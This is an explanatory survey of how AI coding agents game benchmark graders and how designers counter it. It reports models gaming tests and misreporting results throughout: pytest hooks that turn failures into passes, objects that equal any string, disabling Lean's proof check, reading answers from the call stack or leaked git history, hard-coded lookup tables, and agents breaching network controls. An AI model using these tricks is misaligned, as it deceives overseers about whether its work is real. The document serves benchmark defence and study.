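Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE both use the Harbor framework, but Terminal-Bench 2.0 grades in the agent's container and DeepSWE grades in a separate one. Anyone who relies on a score therefore needs to know which grading mode the benchmark used, as well as which framework. Terminal-Bench has since begun to adopt a Harbor component, proposed in October 2026, that lets a grader run submitted code under a restricted account.

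Benchmark designers can counter this exploit family structurally by grading in a separate environment with a narrow handoff, provided that the grader does not have to run what the agent submits. Terminal-Bench's chess task meets that condition because the agent only has to look at a picture of a chessboard and write the winning moves to a file. In the SplitBench version, the grader reads that file up to a size limit and compares the moves with the expected ones, without running any of the agent's code. The agent could alter every test, library and system tool in its own container without affecting this comparison.

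The order task does not meet the condition, because the grader has to run the repaired script. If the tests load the script into their own process, the agent's code can replace the tests' functions in memory, much as o3 replaced the evaluator.

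## False results from submitted code that the grader must run

When the grader runs the repaired script from the order task, the script can usually do anything the tests can do, including reading files and printing text, even in a separate grading environment. If the grader also produces the verdict in that environment, the script can change it. Harbor describes its separate mode as an additional security boundary between the agent and grading, but tasks like this one require the agent's code to cross that boundary.

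### How submitted code produces a false pass

The settings file described earlier rewrites SWE-bench results through a hook, which is a function that the test program pytest calls at a fixed moment, such as when a test finishes. Wang and colleagues' nine-line version changes the outcome of every test to a pass. An agent that adds this file to its patch passes almost every task in the benchmark without repairing anything. The correct tests do run, but their reported results are false. A patch can also print lines that look like passing results, which Houlamy and colleagues found that SWE-bench's developers acknowledge in the grader's code. The grader catches such lines only if the test command also exits with an error.

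Submitted code can also corrupt a test's comparison instead of its report. Most tests end by checking whether the submission's return value equals an expected one. In Python, an object can define its own rule for equality, which the test's comparison then follows. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a contradictory test from the web framework Django that required one error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrapped the error code in an object that counted as equal to any string, so both comparisons succeeded. In another Django task, o3 made two objects compare as unequal until the test had sorted them, and as equal afterwards.

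Neither model had to edit a test, and altered comparisons still worked when Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only and reverted any edits before scoring. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4 classify the runs that passed tasks with contradictory tests. GPT-5 and o3 used each of four strategies, including altered comparisons, in more than 14% of their passing runs, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. No honest solution could pass these tasks, so the figures show which methods these 2025 models preferred when they cheated, but don't measure how often they choose such methods in ordinary work.

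A submission can also weaken the tool that checks it, as in the Lean run described earlier. Lean first turns the source text into a formal proof, and a small program called the kernel then checks that the proof establishes the theorem. The setting Zheng and colleagues found in the agent's source file was a debugging option that skips this check. The grader correctly reported a successful build, but the build no longer showed that the kernel had checked the proof.

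Some graders run submitted code by opening a submitted file. Loading a Python pickle file, for example, runs its instructions for rebuilding objects, and these can call functions that the file specifies.

Zheng and colleagues examined two other runs in which the submitted code, once running, could reach information or files that the grader used. In one, the agent had to write a program that decides whether two mathematical answers are equivalent. The submitted program found the expected verdict by searching the chain of functions that had called it. In the other, the agent had to compute walking, jumping and running movements for a simulated robot. Its program contained a function that edited the grader's model file, reducing the robot's mass to almost nothing and removing the damping from its joints. Almost any movement could then satisfy the physics checks. The agent also corrected a file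 path so that the function would find the model file during grading.

In both runs, the agent's own commands only wrote files in its workspace, which was permitted. These files included the program the task asked for. The harmful actions happened later, when the grader loaded that program, so a monitor that tracks only which files the agent touches would not detect them.

### Split verification in SplitBench

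Houlamy and colleagues built SplitBench on the assumption that submitted code takes over the entire container it runs in, so they keep both the expected answers and the pass/fail decision outside that container. They explain the design with a DeepSWE task about ABS, a small scripting language whose interpreter is written in Go. The agent has to add a step size to the language's slices, so that `"abcdef"[::2]` returns every second character, `"ace"`, and a step of −1 reverses a list.

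The benchmark's original test keeps the expression, the expected value and the comparison in one Go file, which runs together with the agent's modified interpreter. SplitBench divides the same test into six steps:

1. **Capture.** After the agent's container stops, SplitBench collects the files that the agent changed in the interpreter's repository, leaving out test files and the build cache.
2. **Replay.** It copies these files onto a fresh copy of the task's original container image, builds the interpreter once, and saves the result as a snapshot.
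3. **Challenge.** The Oracle, a trusted component that alone holds the hidden data, releases the expressions for one case. A case is a single test, or a group of tests that the original benchmark runs together. The challenge includes `"abcdef"[::2]` but not `"ace"`.
4. **Execution.** SplitBench starts a new container from the snapshot. An adapter, which is a small program inside it, runs the interpreter on each expression and returns the type and value of each result, without judging them.
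5. **Validation.** SplitBench checks that the reply is a single value in JSON, a plain data format, and that it has the declared fields and stays within the size limits.
6. **Judgement.** The Oracle compares the returned values with its own and decides whether the case passes.

An attempt passes only if all its cases pass. A crash, a timeout or a malformed reply fails the case, because the submitted code could have caused it. If the container software fails, the attempt has no verdict and does not count as a pass.

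The agent's code can still replace the adapter and return a made-up reply. But reporting that all tests passed does not help, because the Oracle compares values. To forge the right value, the code would have to return `"ace"`, which appears nowhere in the container. The code first receives the expressions during grading and has no network connection to send them out. SplitBench then destroys the container after the case, along with everything the code wrote there. If the tests are good, the easiest way to return the right values is to implement the slices.

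Only the hidden data and a random seed have to stay secret, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. The person running the evaluation chooses the seed. Where the original tests use random inputs, the Oracle derives them from this seed, so an agent that has read the Oracle's code still cannot predict them. The Oracle's judgement is deterministic and SplitBench stores every reply, so anyone with the hidden data can recompute a verdict later.

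The same arrangement would work for the order task. The Oracle would release order files, the adapter would run the repaired script on them and return the totals, and the Oracle would compare these with the correct totals.

This design blocks most of the methods described above. A pytest hook can still rewrite test reports, but the Oracle does not use those reports for tests that it judges by value. An object with its own equality rule must be converted to plain JSON before it leaves the container, and the Oracle then applies its own comparison. Code that searches the calling functions for the expected verdict fails because they do not contain it. If a task asks only for a data file, as the chess task does, SplitBench never executes anything in that file.

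The Lean exploit needs a further change, because an adapter that reported only a successful build could be accurate even when the proof was invalid. In one of the converted tasks, a Terminal-Bench exercise, the tests require only that a proof file compile and contain certain strings. Attacking agents passed it by disabling one of the prover's soundness checks, or by redefining addition so that the theorem became trivial. In a design-level repair, the untrusted build would produce a finished proof, and a trusted kernel would check it using its own settings and its own statement of the theorem.

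For the robot task, the Oracle would similarly have to test the returned movements against a copy of the robot model that the submission cannot access. That may be hard to do in SplitBench, which limits an Oracle's time and memory and lets it import only computational modules, such as a math library.

### Interference between test cases

One test can affect another if both run in the same container, even when the submitted code can't access the expected answers. Houlamy and colleagues found this in polyglot-c-py, the Terminal-Bench task mentioned earlier in which the Python version of a program could replace the compiled C version. A submission whose C code prints nothing can pass if the replacement prints the expected answer.

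SplitBench runs the two versions in separate containers, so the Python version has no access to the C program that the grader will test. The containers share only the snapshot, which SplitBench creates before it releases any challenge. This change removes the route for every task with several cases, even if the task's author did not think of the danger. The converted task could still be exploited because its tests use three fixed inputs. An attacking agent later passed it by submitting a table of the three answers.

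### Converting existing benchmarks

Many existing benchmark tasks can be converted to split verification. Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1 and succeeded with 180. One Claude Opus 5.5 agent rewrote the grading of each task while keeping the original test cases and conditions, and another looked for ways to break the result. The conversion would have cost a median of about $10 per task at public prices.

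Converting a task is harder than the price suggests. The converted slicing task covers 12 original tests with 109 inputs, and needs about 300 lines of code for the adapter and 259 for the Oracle. The reviewing agent found problems in 173 of the 180 conversions before it approved them, and 67 tasks had at least one security problem. In one case, the Oracle used a number from the submission to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have exhausted the machine's memory.

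Conversion changed few verdicts. In the comparison described earlier, SplitBench and the benchmarks' own graders agreed 98.7% of the time. Besides the 12 disagreements over changed test files, five occurred because the original grader counted a crash as a pass, and one involved a program that behaved differently between runs. The tasks also stayed about as difficult as before. Over two rounds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 121 and 120 tasks under the original graders, and 118 and 125 under SplitBench. GPT 6.1 Sol solved 142 in both rounds under the original graders, and 140 and 134 under SplitBench.

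The converting agents also prepared 429 attacks tailored to individual tasks. Most of the original graders were easy to deceive, and they accepted 230 of the attacks, including one that deleted a vulnerable file instead of repairing it. SplitBench accepted none, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Houlamy and colleagues included a converted task only after every attack prepared for it had failed. The result shows that agents can adapt the tasks to withstand known attacks, but not how the tasks fare against new ones.

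### What passed under a determined attack

A separate experiment tested new attacks. Claude Opus 5.5 was told to pass each converted task without solving it. It tried each task once with a general description of SplitBench, and once with the task's adapter and the Oracle's code as well. It never had the hidden data. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts.

| Outcome | General description only | Grading code included |
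|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected by SplitBench | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed through weak original tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using only public answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench itself | 0 | 0 |

Most of the successful attacks exploited weak tests, which SplitBench had inherited from 34 of the original tasks. The two conversion errors were ordinary mistakes that the reviewing agent had missed. One conversion did not grade the server the task required. In the other, a comment in the Oracle's code for the chess task contained the expected answer, and an attacker with access to that code copied the answer.

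The limits of split verification are clearer in the three faked implementations. In one, the agent had to add rolling-window statistics to the narwhals library. Its code forwarded the tests' requests to pandas, a library that already computes these statistics. In another, the agent had to make a library reject text that contained line breaks. It left the library unchanged and replaced the adapter's function with one that reported a rejection if it found a line break. In the third, which concerned a networking library, the submitted code prevented the tests from running and wrote the adapter's reply itself.

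The agent needed no hidden data for the networking fake, because it could work out the expected outcomes, such as an error or a blocked call, from the task and the Oracle's code. Hiding the expected answers gives little protection when there are only a few possible answers or when they follow from the instructions. A test that requires a particular string of characters is much harder to pass with a forged reply than one that requires an error. Task authors can strengthen split verification by asking for outputs that are hard to guess.

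The original graders rejected all three fakes, but only because the agent had written them for SplitBench's adapters. Houlamy and colleagues argue that taking over the original test program would be easier, since the code could report a pass without producing any correct values.

They also ran the attacker against the original graders. The safeguards intervened in 264 of 360 attempts, leaving 96 that finished, a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Of those, 71 passed without solving the task. When SplitBench graded the same files, it rejected 55 of the 71. Most of these relied on planted files, altered test settings or control over the test program, none of which counts towards a SplitBench verdict. Some of the difference may be because the agent had aimed these attacks at another grader, as with the three fakes.

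The finding that no attack exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself is also narrow. One model made one attempt per task at each level of knowledge. Its instructions forbade it to escape the container, gain wider privileges, or attack the components that control network access. Houlamy and colleagues themselves reviewed those components and the container settings. Their experiment supports separating the running of code from the judging of its outputs, provided that the containers are secure.

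### Tasks and tests that the split leaves out

Of the 22 tasks that did not convert, ten are the Terminal-Bench tasks mentioned earlier that do not fit a file handoff. Another four set a speed target. SplitBench cannot judge speed because the submitted code controls the container it runs in, so no time measured there is trustworthy. The other eight failed for practical reasons. Four were too large, one needed a more powerful machine, two came with reference solutions that failed the benchmark's own tests, and a safety classifier stopped the agent converting the last one.

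The same restriction rules out other kinds of task. SplitBench can check only what a submission returns within one case. It therefore cannot grade work that needs network access during grading, or a property that appears only across several fresh runs. It also cannot check how a program reached its result.

In many converted tasks, the separation is incomplete. Most DeepSWE tasks include regression tests, sometimes thousands of them, which check that existing features still work. Houlamy and colleagues considered it impractical to rewrite each one, so 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions accept the pass or fail that the original test program reports. Submitted code can still forge these reports. It cannot pass the task by forgery alone, because the Oracle still judges the requested feature by its values. But an agent could add the feature, break something else, and hide the damage with forged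 regression results. For these tasks, a SplitBench pass is better evidence that the new feature works than that the rest of the software still works.

### Contest graders and Harbor's Rewardkit Worker

Programming contest organisers have long had to grade code they do not trust. According to Houlamy and colleagues, Martin Mareš recommended in a 2021 survey of attacks on contest graders that the trusted parts of the grader be kept apart from the submission, that the submission run in a sandbox, and that the two communicate through a narrow, well-defined interface. This is fairly simple in the usual contest format, where a program receives an input and prints an answer, and the grader checks that answer separately from the submission by comparing it with the correct one. MirrorCode, a 2026 benchmark in which agents rebuild programs from their behaviour, works in the same way.

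Agent benchmarks are harder to grade like this because an agent submits changes to a whole workspace instead of one program, and because unit tests usually call the submitted functions directly instead of reading printed output. SplitBench captures a limited set of files from the workspace and uses an adapter to turn the tests' function calls into inputs and outputs.

Harbor has taken a lighter approach. Its package for writing graders, Rewardkit, normally runs all its checks inside the grading container. According to Harbor, the framework copies the test folder into the container, then Rewardkit checks the agent's workspace and writes the score to a file. After an audit of Terminal-Bench's graders, Harbor's developers proposed the Rewardkit Worker, the restricted-account component mentioned earlier. Code that runs under the restricted account cannot write the score file or read the expected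 answers, as long as the permissions are correct.

The Worker and SplitBench both rest on the idea that submitted code should not report its own result, but Houlamy and colleagues identify three differences:

- The Worker leaves the expected answers in the container where the submitted code runs. File permissions protect them, so the design depends on the task's container image and on the operating system's kernel. SplitBench never puts the answers there.
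- Each task's author decides whether to use the Worker and which signals to trust. A grader that relies on the submitted program's exit code, for instance, can still fail open. SplitBench applies the split to every task, apart from the regression tests.
- All test cases share one container under the Worker, so it does not by itself prevent the kind of interference found in polyglot-c-py.

This comparison comes from SplitBench's developers, who did not test the Worker experimentally. They say the Worker narrows the routes to the expected answers and the score, while SplitBench removes the route to the answers by construction. The Worker is probably easier for task authors, because they can keep their tests in one container and do not have to write a separate Oracle.

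## Finding the answers instead of working them out

Split verification keeps the expected answers out of the container where submitted code runs. But an agent may find the answers while it is still working, or the model may know them from training. In these cases every part of the grader can work correctly and the agent still gets the reward, because its submission matches the right result.

The design change that helps depends on where the answer lies.

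| Where the answer lies | Example in the order task | Design change |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | A file of correct totals next to the sample orders | Supply only the inputs the task requires |
| Version history and build products | A later version of the repository that contains the repaired script | Remove later history and leftover copies |
| The grader's running process | Correct totals in memory while the grader calls the script | Keep the answers in another process or on another machine |
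| Network | The correct totals on a public website | Cut off the network or limit it to an allowlist |
| Training data | The repaired script, which the model saw in training | Write new tasks or keep tasks private |

### Files in the workspace

In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent receives a 50-megabyte log from a computer service. It has to list the trace IDs (labels for individual requests) of entries with certain error codes in a certain time window. An honest solution takes about eight tool calls to read the log, filter it, remove duplicates and write the list. In one run, OpenAI's o3 listed the contents of the task folder and found a metadata file that the instructions did not mention. The file belonged to the grader and contained the finished list. The model copied the list in two tool calls.

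The list was correct, so the grader marked it as correct. Recomputation catches an agent that reports a false result, so it could not detect this exploit. Only a separate rule, which flagged any attempt to read the metadata folder, revealed it.

Models often treat such a file as a legitimate resource. In a typical reasoning trace, the model guessed that the folder held an index or summaries and that checking it first would be more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes of logs. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploit runs of all kinds included an explicit justification. An instruction not to cheat may therefore have little effect on a model that does not regard reading the file as cheating.

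Thaman fixed this by changing what the container holds. In the stricter version, the agent has a read-only folder with the inputs for the current step, an output folder, and a scratch folder that the grader ignores. If a later step needs earlier results, the framework copies them in. The metadata folder is no longer in the container, and o3 then solved the log task legitimately. This change alone reduced exploits across the benchmark.

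The approach works because only files on a list of required inputs may enter the container. This keeps out any answer file that the author has forgotten, which a list of files to hide would miss.

Giving the agent only the inputs it needs does not help when one of those inputs contains the answer. Zheng and colleagues found leaks through services the agent had to use, such as a mailbox or a chat database, and through the task prompt itself. In these cases the task author has to remove the answer from the service or restrict what the agent can query, which requires a decision for each task.

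### Version history and build products

Many coding tasks are based on repairs that programmers have already made. The environment's developer picks a fixed issue from a public repository and returns the repository to the base commit, its state just before the fix. Hidden tests then check whether the agent's repair works. A full copy of the repository may still include the original fix, which is a correct answer to the task.

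Returning to an older version does not delete the newer ones. Git, the usual version-control system, stores each commit, a snapshot of the project, in a database. Branches and tags are named pointers to commits. If a developer moves or deletes a pointer, the commits it led to disappear from the ordinary history but stay in the database until Git prunes them. By default, pruning keeps recent commits and any still listed in Git's record of earlier pointer positions. A repository that seems to end at the base commit can therefore still contain the fix.

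Zhang and colleagues found three types of leak while training and testing their models:

- **Git history.** On a Django task from SWE-bench, the model displayed the commit with the fix and then made the same change.
- **Build products.** In CodeWorld, their feature-development environment, the model copied the missing code from a folder of files that an earlier build had left behind.
- **Parallel source directories.** In FeatureBench, a benchmark for feature development, the model recovered the code from a second copy of the source and then repaired the import errors.

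Models also found copies in package archives and caches. In one early training run, they used leaked code in 12.33% of all CodeWorld trajectories and in 42.84% of those that training reinforced with a positive reward.

The researchers ran eight attempts at each task and calculated each attempt's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other seven from its own. If one attempt copies the solution and earns 1 while seven honest attempts earn 0, the copying attempt has an advantage of 1 and each honest attempt has an advantage of −1/7. Training then makes the actions in the copying attempt more likely and those in the honest attempts less likely. This could easily happen in CodeWorld, where the model used for screening failed all eight attempts at about 83% of the tasks.

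Zhang and colleagues then removed the revealing history, build products, installed copies of the target projects, and parallel source directories. Gui (2026) reports in *Coding or Cheating?* that two other projects, SWE-Bench Pro Verified and Lego-RL, also remove leftover Git objects and hidden tests.

This clean-up applies to every task built the same way, so it is broader than a patch. But it covers only the places someone has thought to check, and a copy in an overlooked cache would survive. Building the container from the base commit alone is safer because the fix never enters it, provided that no package the author installs includes a later version of the same code.

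### Models keep looking after the leaks are gone

Gui tested whether models look for a leaked fix when there is none to find. Nine models each made three attempts at 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed all later commits from the repositories, pruned the leftover objects and blocked the network. The agents could read files but not change them. Since no search could succeed, the study measures attempts, which Gui divides into three levels of severity:

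- **Low:** the agent looks for later commits on other branches, or tries to download the fix from the project's website.
- **High:** the agent searches Git's internal storage, including for commits that no branch or tag leads to.
- **Critical:** the agent searches the rest of the file system for a newer copy of the source or the hidden tests, or probes the limits of its container.

Listing the full history with a routine command does not count, because programmers do this all the time. Remembering the fix from training does not count either.

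Nearly every model made such attempts, and they occurred on 18 of the 20 tasks, but the models differed widely. MiniMax M3.1 Flash made attempts on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. On the same ten, Kimi K2.7 did no more than query installed packages on one task, which was about a build failure. Gui considers such queries ordinary engineering there. Claude Opus 4.8 also queried packages on that task, and Gui recorded nothing else from it on any of the 20.

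The searches can escalate within a single run. In one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to fix a race condition (an error that depends on the timing of two operations) in the Linux kernel. The model reasoned that benchmark developers often copy a whole repository and return it to an earlier commit, so the fix might still be present. It looked for later commits and for commits that no branch pointed to, tried to reach the kernel's website, and checked the package caches for another copy of the source. When all of this failed, it went back to its own plan. Gui points out that the same kind of search on a programmer's own computer could reach private files, other repositories and passwords.

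Gui chose tasks that were hard enough to provoke this behaviour, so the results do not show how often models look for answers in ordinary work. Some of the recorded commands are also ambiguous. An agent that lists the installed libraries may be looking for a newer copy of the code, or it may be checking which libraries it can use.

Gui also reports that harder tasks drew attempts from more models, measuring difficulty by how much reward varied between runs. A weakness of this measure is that reward varies as little on a task that every run fails as on one that every run solves.

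Gui believes the models learned to search for fixes during training, in environments that leaked them. The study didn't observe any training, so this is an interpretation. It is plausible because, in a training run reported by Zhang and colleagues, copied code earned a large share of the rewards.

The result means that removing a leak protects the score but doesn't stop the model from looking for answers, and a model that keeps looking will find the next leak the designer overlooks. Gui cites audits of other models in which naming the forbidden sources in the prompt reduced attempts to use them, while disabling the network did not eliminate the attempts.

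### The grader's running process

Some graders hold the answer in memory while they run the submission. Houlamy and colleagues recount a case, reported by METR in 2025, in which a model inspected Python's call stack and retrieved an answer the grader had already calculated.

The call stack is the list of functions that have started but not yet finished. In the order task, a test function might calculate the correct totals, store them in a variable, and then call a function in the agent's script. The test function has not finished, so it is still on the stack, and Python lets the script read the test function's variables. The script can then return the correct totals without adding up the orders. The submitted program in the Terminal-Bench 3 task about equivalent mathematical answers used the same method.

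Hiding answer files from the workspace does not help, because the agent can write code that reads the answer from the right place during grading, without seeing it while it works.

Having the grader calculate the totals after the script returns would stop the simplest version of the exploit, but a script in the same process might still find and call the function that calculates them. Running the script in its own process prevents it from reaching the grader through the call stack, because each process has its own stack. If both processes use the same account, the script may still be able to read the grader's files or memory. Running the script on a separate machine, or in a container that never receives the answers, prevents that too.

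SplitBench uses such a container, but it protects only the grader's copy of the answers. It helps little if another copy is available online.

### The network

The isolated grader in the telecom task described earlier could not prevent an agent from downloading the answers. According to Zheng and colleagues, the task's public repository contained the answers in two files of labels showing which records belong together.

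Houlamy and colleagues cite evaluations in which agents searched the internet for walkthroughs and answers, or installed a newer version of the software they were working on, which already contained the fix.

Cutting off the network removes all of these routes, but how much this matters depends on the tasks. It closed few of the routes that Zheng and colleagues studied, since most of those leaks were local. Gui cites a 2026 report by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, about a frontier model that had retrieved the existing fix in most of its successful solutions. The model's score fell substantially when Cursor blocked both the Git history and the web. Because Cursor blocked them together, the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from cutting off the network.

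Some tasks need the internet, for example to install packages. If the author knows in advance which packages the agent will need, the simplest solution is to put them in the container and leave the network off. Otherwise, the author can use an allowlist, which permits connections only to named domains.

In SplitBench, the agent's container has no direct connection to the outside. A proxy forwards requests to permitted domains. It rejects a request if the permitted name resolves to an internal address or if the encrypted connection names a different host, so an agent cannot use a permitted name to disguise another destination.

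The connection to the model needs separate protection because the model's provider may also offer web search, code execution and file storage through the same interface. A search that runs on the provider's computers never passes through the proxy, so an agent could look up an answer even though its container has no general internet access. Stored files could also carry information from one run to another. SplitBench therefore sends model requests through a relay that by default forwards only requests for the model's output. The relay also adds the access credentials, so the agent never holds a key that it could use elsewhere.

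An allowlist cannot control what the agent does within a permitted service, because the proxy checks only where a connection goes and not what it carries. If a task allows access to a code-hosting site for one package, the agent may be able to read every public repository there, including one with the task's solution. A package server may offer the newer version that contains the fix. An author could run a server with only approved versions, but someone would again have to decide what belongs on it, and the server may have flaws.

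In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation used flaws in a package server they were allowed to use to bypass network controls. They also broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Houlamy and colleagues say the agents were looking for material related to their tasks, but METR, which investigated the incident in August 2026, thought they were mainly trying to find out how the grader worked.

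### The model's training data

A model without a network connection may still remember an answer from its training. In one of Gui's runs, GLM-5.3 Flash had to fix a video decoder in FFmpeg and recalled that the project already had a fix. It tried to download the current source code, checked that the connection had failed, and looked for later commits in the repository. It finally worked out a repair by analysing the code. The log shows the attempts to download the source, but nobody can tell how much the model's memory contributed to the repair.

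Researchers disagree about whether remembering an answer is an exploit. Gui counts it as honest work because the knowledge is already in the model when the run begins. Houlamy and colleagues list it among the ways to pass without solving the task, but think an evaluation framework can't prevent it. Programmers also rely on solutions they remember, so recall may be harmless in everyday use. In a benchmark it is a problem, because the score is supposed to indicate how the model will do on tasks it has not seen.

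OpenAI no longer reports results on SWE-bench Verified. According to Gui, one reason it gave was contamination, meaning that models had seen benchmark material in training. Some attacks on SplitBench also passed using only published answers. Hidden test inputs can expose a memorised list of outputs but not a memorised repair, which is correct and so works on any input.

Changes to the container, the grader or the network can't remove solutions that a model learned in training, so developers have to address the problem through their choice of tasks. A newly written task has no earlier solution for the model to have learned, but this protection weakens once developers publish the task and later models train on it. Keeping the task private makes the protection last longer.

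Both a task and its solution have to be new, because keeping the task private does not help if its answer is already public. Gui's tasks came from a private collection that shares no tasks with the well-known benchmarks. But the fixes were in public repositories, and Gui accepts that a model may remember a project's entire source code.

Keeping answers private also protects against online searches. If the developers of the telecom task had kept the labels out of their public repository, the agent could not have downloaded them from there, even with full internet access. However, outsiders cannot fully check a private benchmark. As a compromise, Thaman plans to make most of the Reward Hacking Benchmark public and share some grader components and hidden data only under an access agreement.

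### A correct answer has no record of its origin

All of these measures are meant to keep the answer away from the agent. If they fail, stricter checks of the final result do not help, because a copied answer can be just as correct as an inferred one, as the telecom task showed. The grader in that task could have required a matching program and run it on new records, where the published labels would be useless, but that would have changed the task.

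Another option is to collect evidence while the agent works. In BenchShield, Zheng and colleagues' system, the description of the telecom task reserves the labels for the grader. It allows internet access but forbids using the published copy of the labels, and it lists whether the agent inferred the groupings from the records or copied them as a question for review. During the run, BenchShield identifies file and network access from the agent's commands. Separate language models then review different parts of the evidence, such as the outside resources the agent used and the files it submitted. BenchShield reported a violation in the run where the agent copied the labels, although the benchmark itself still gave that run a reward of 1.

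Zheng and colleagues tested this approach on several kinds of exploit, including leakage. They used 60 tasks where it was impossible to tell from the task files alone whether an agent had used a flaw.

| Type of run | Runs | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no exposed flaw | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, flaw present | 50 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Deliberate exploit | 60 | 50 | 2 | 8 |

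BenchShield was right in 96% of the cases where it gave a verdict. A detector given only the task, the agent's transcript and the result reached 36%. Infrastructure records therefore helped a great deal, but BenchShield still wrongly flagged three honest runs and gave no verdict on 18 others. The deliberate exploits were replays of recorded runs, so the test does not show how well BenchShield would detect an agent trying to hide the source of its answers.

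The records also have gaps. BenchShield identifies network access from the text of the agent's commands and does not cover programs that open low-level network connections directly. If the model remembers an answer from training, the record of files and connections does not show it.

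## Hard-coded answers and solutions that only pass the tests

An agent can earn the reward with a program that, unlike a copied answer, gives wrong results on most inputs or leaves out part of the task, as long as the grader's tests do not reveal it. The program may be a lookup table, a hollow implementation or a partial solution.

A lookup table stores the answers to test inputs that the agent knows. In the order task, the script would recognise each sample file and print the totals that the tests expect. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to build a compiler and instead submitted 2,900 lines of code built around a table of memorised test inputs. A smaller version of this exploit adds special handling for one tested case to an otherwise real program. *FrogNano* (2026), on training a small coding model, counts a patch as reward hacking if it uses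 a particular value or threshold to pick out the example in a bug report and leaves the defect in place.

A hollow implementation has no real logic and may not need stored answers. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes an early case involving GenProg, a system that evolves program repairs. GenProg had to sort a list and returned an empty one, which passed because the test checked only that the output was in order. Hollow implementations were the most common strategy among the exploits that Bercovich and colleagues elicited.

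A partial solution uses a real method that works on the tested inputs but not in general. For example, the order script might subtract refunds correctly unless a customer has two of them. The test result does not show whether the agent knew its solution was incomplete or made an honest mistake. Gabor and colleagues found solutions that use exhaustive search on small inputs and return a fixed answer for large ones. They class these "heuristic solutions" as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, because they could be a best effort at a problem the agent cannot solve.

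### How often agents fit their code to the tests

In 2025, Zhong and colleagues used ImpossibleBench's contradictory tests to measure this behaviour. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in two ways. The one-off version changes a single expected value, so a test might require the code to report that 7 is not prime. The conflicting version keeps the original check and adds one that contradicts it. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that the original solution or an empty patch could pass. The agents' instructions gave the written task priority over the tests, so every pass counts as cheating.

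GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote a special case for the altered test, like a prime-number function with an exception for 7. In a conflicting task, GPT-4.1 wrote code that checked for the exact attribute name used in a test and, if it matched, returned the string the test expected.

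Stricter instructions helped more here than in METR's experiment with o3, but not reliably. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, changing the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest prompt. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the model stop and flag the task for a person lowered GPT-5's rate further, to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

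Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, most of them solvable. Each problem came in a folder with instructions, a solution file, a test script and a file of test cases with their answers. The agents could read and edit all of these files. Without telling the agents, the researchers held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. In nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's rules. The table shows how many solutions by three commercial coding agents relied on hard-coded answers or heuristics.

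| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded, 145 problems with sound tests | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Heuristic, 145 problems with sound tests | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Hard-coded, 9 problems with faulty tests | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Heuristic, 9 problems with faulty tests | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Hard-coding was rare when the tests were sound and common when they were faulty, although nine problems are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A May 2026 revision of the study added newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no significant trend over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell as capability rose. Gabor and colleagues caution that this may only mean the behaviour has moved to harder tasks.

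In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) reports similar results for newer models. Eight models, among them Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each made five attempts at each of nine problems with faulty tests. They hard-coded answers or edited test files in 85 of 360 runs (23.6%), and hard-coding accounted for 50 of the 85. On nine control problems with correct tests, the rate was close to zero. The 23.6% rate is probably higher than it would be for models in general, because Gomez left out six models that rarely cheated in a first screening.

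Gomez also tried giving the agents a written policy against reward hacking and a tool for reporting broken tests. Together these lowered the rate to 5.3%, with no detectable change in how many problems the agents solved. Faulty tests that reject correct solutions therefore seem to be a common reason for hard-coding, and repairing them should remove much of the incentive. An agent that knows the inputs to a correct test could still hard-code the answers.

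### Hidden inputs, fresh inputs and recomputation

A lookup table works only for inputs the agent has seen or can predict, so the simplest countermeasure is to keep the test inputs out of the workspace. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on their SWE-bench tasks fell almost to zero. But the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks, probably because tests help an agent find its mistakes and settle details that the instructions leave open. A common compromise is to show the agent some tests and grade it on others.

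Hidden tests help prevent hard-coded answers only while their contents stay secret. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), on agents that rebuild existing applications, describes hidden tests that omitted the expected text but printed it whenever a wrong program failed, so anyone who could rerun the tests could collect the answers. A fixed set of inputs can also leak through publication or repeated attempts with feedback.

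Fresh inputs avoid this problem because the grader generates them from a secret random seed after the agent has stopped working, so there is no list to leak. These inputs have no stored answers, so the grader has to recompute them. In the order task, a generator would produce new order files, the submitted script would total them, and a trusted script outside the submitted script's container would calculate the correct totals.

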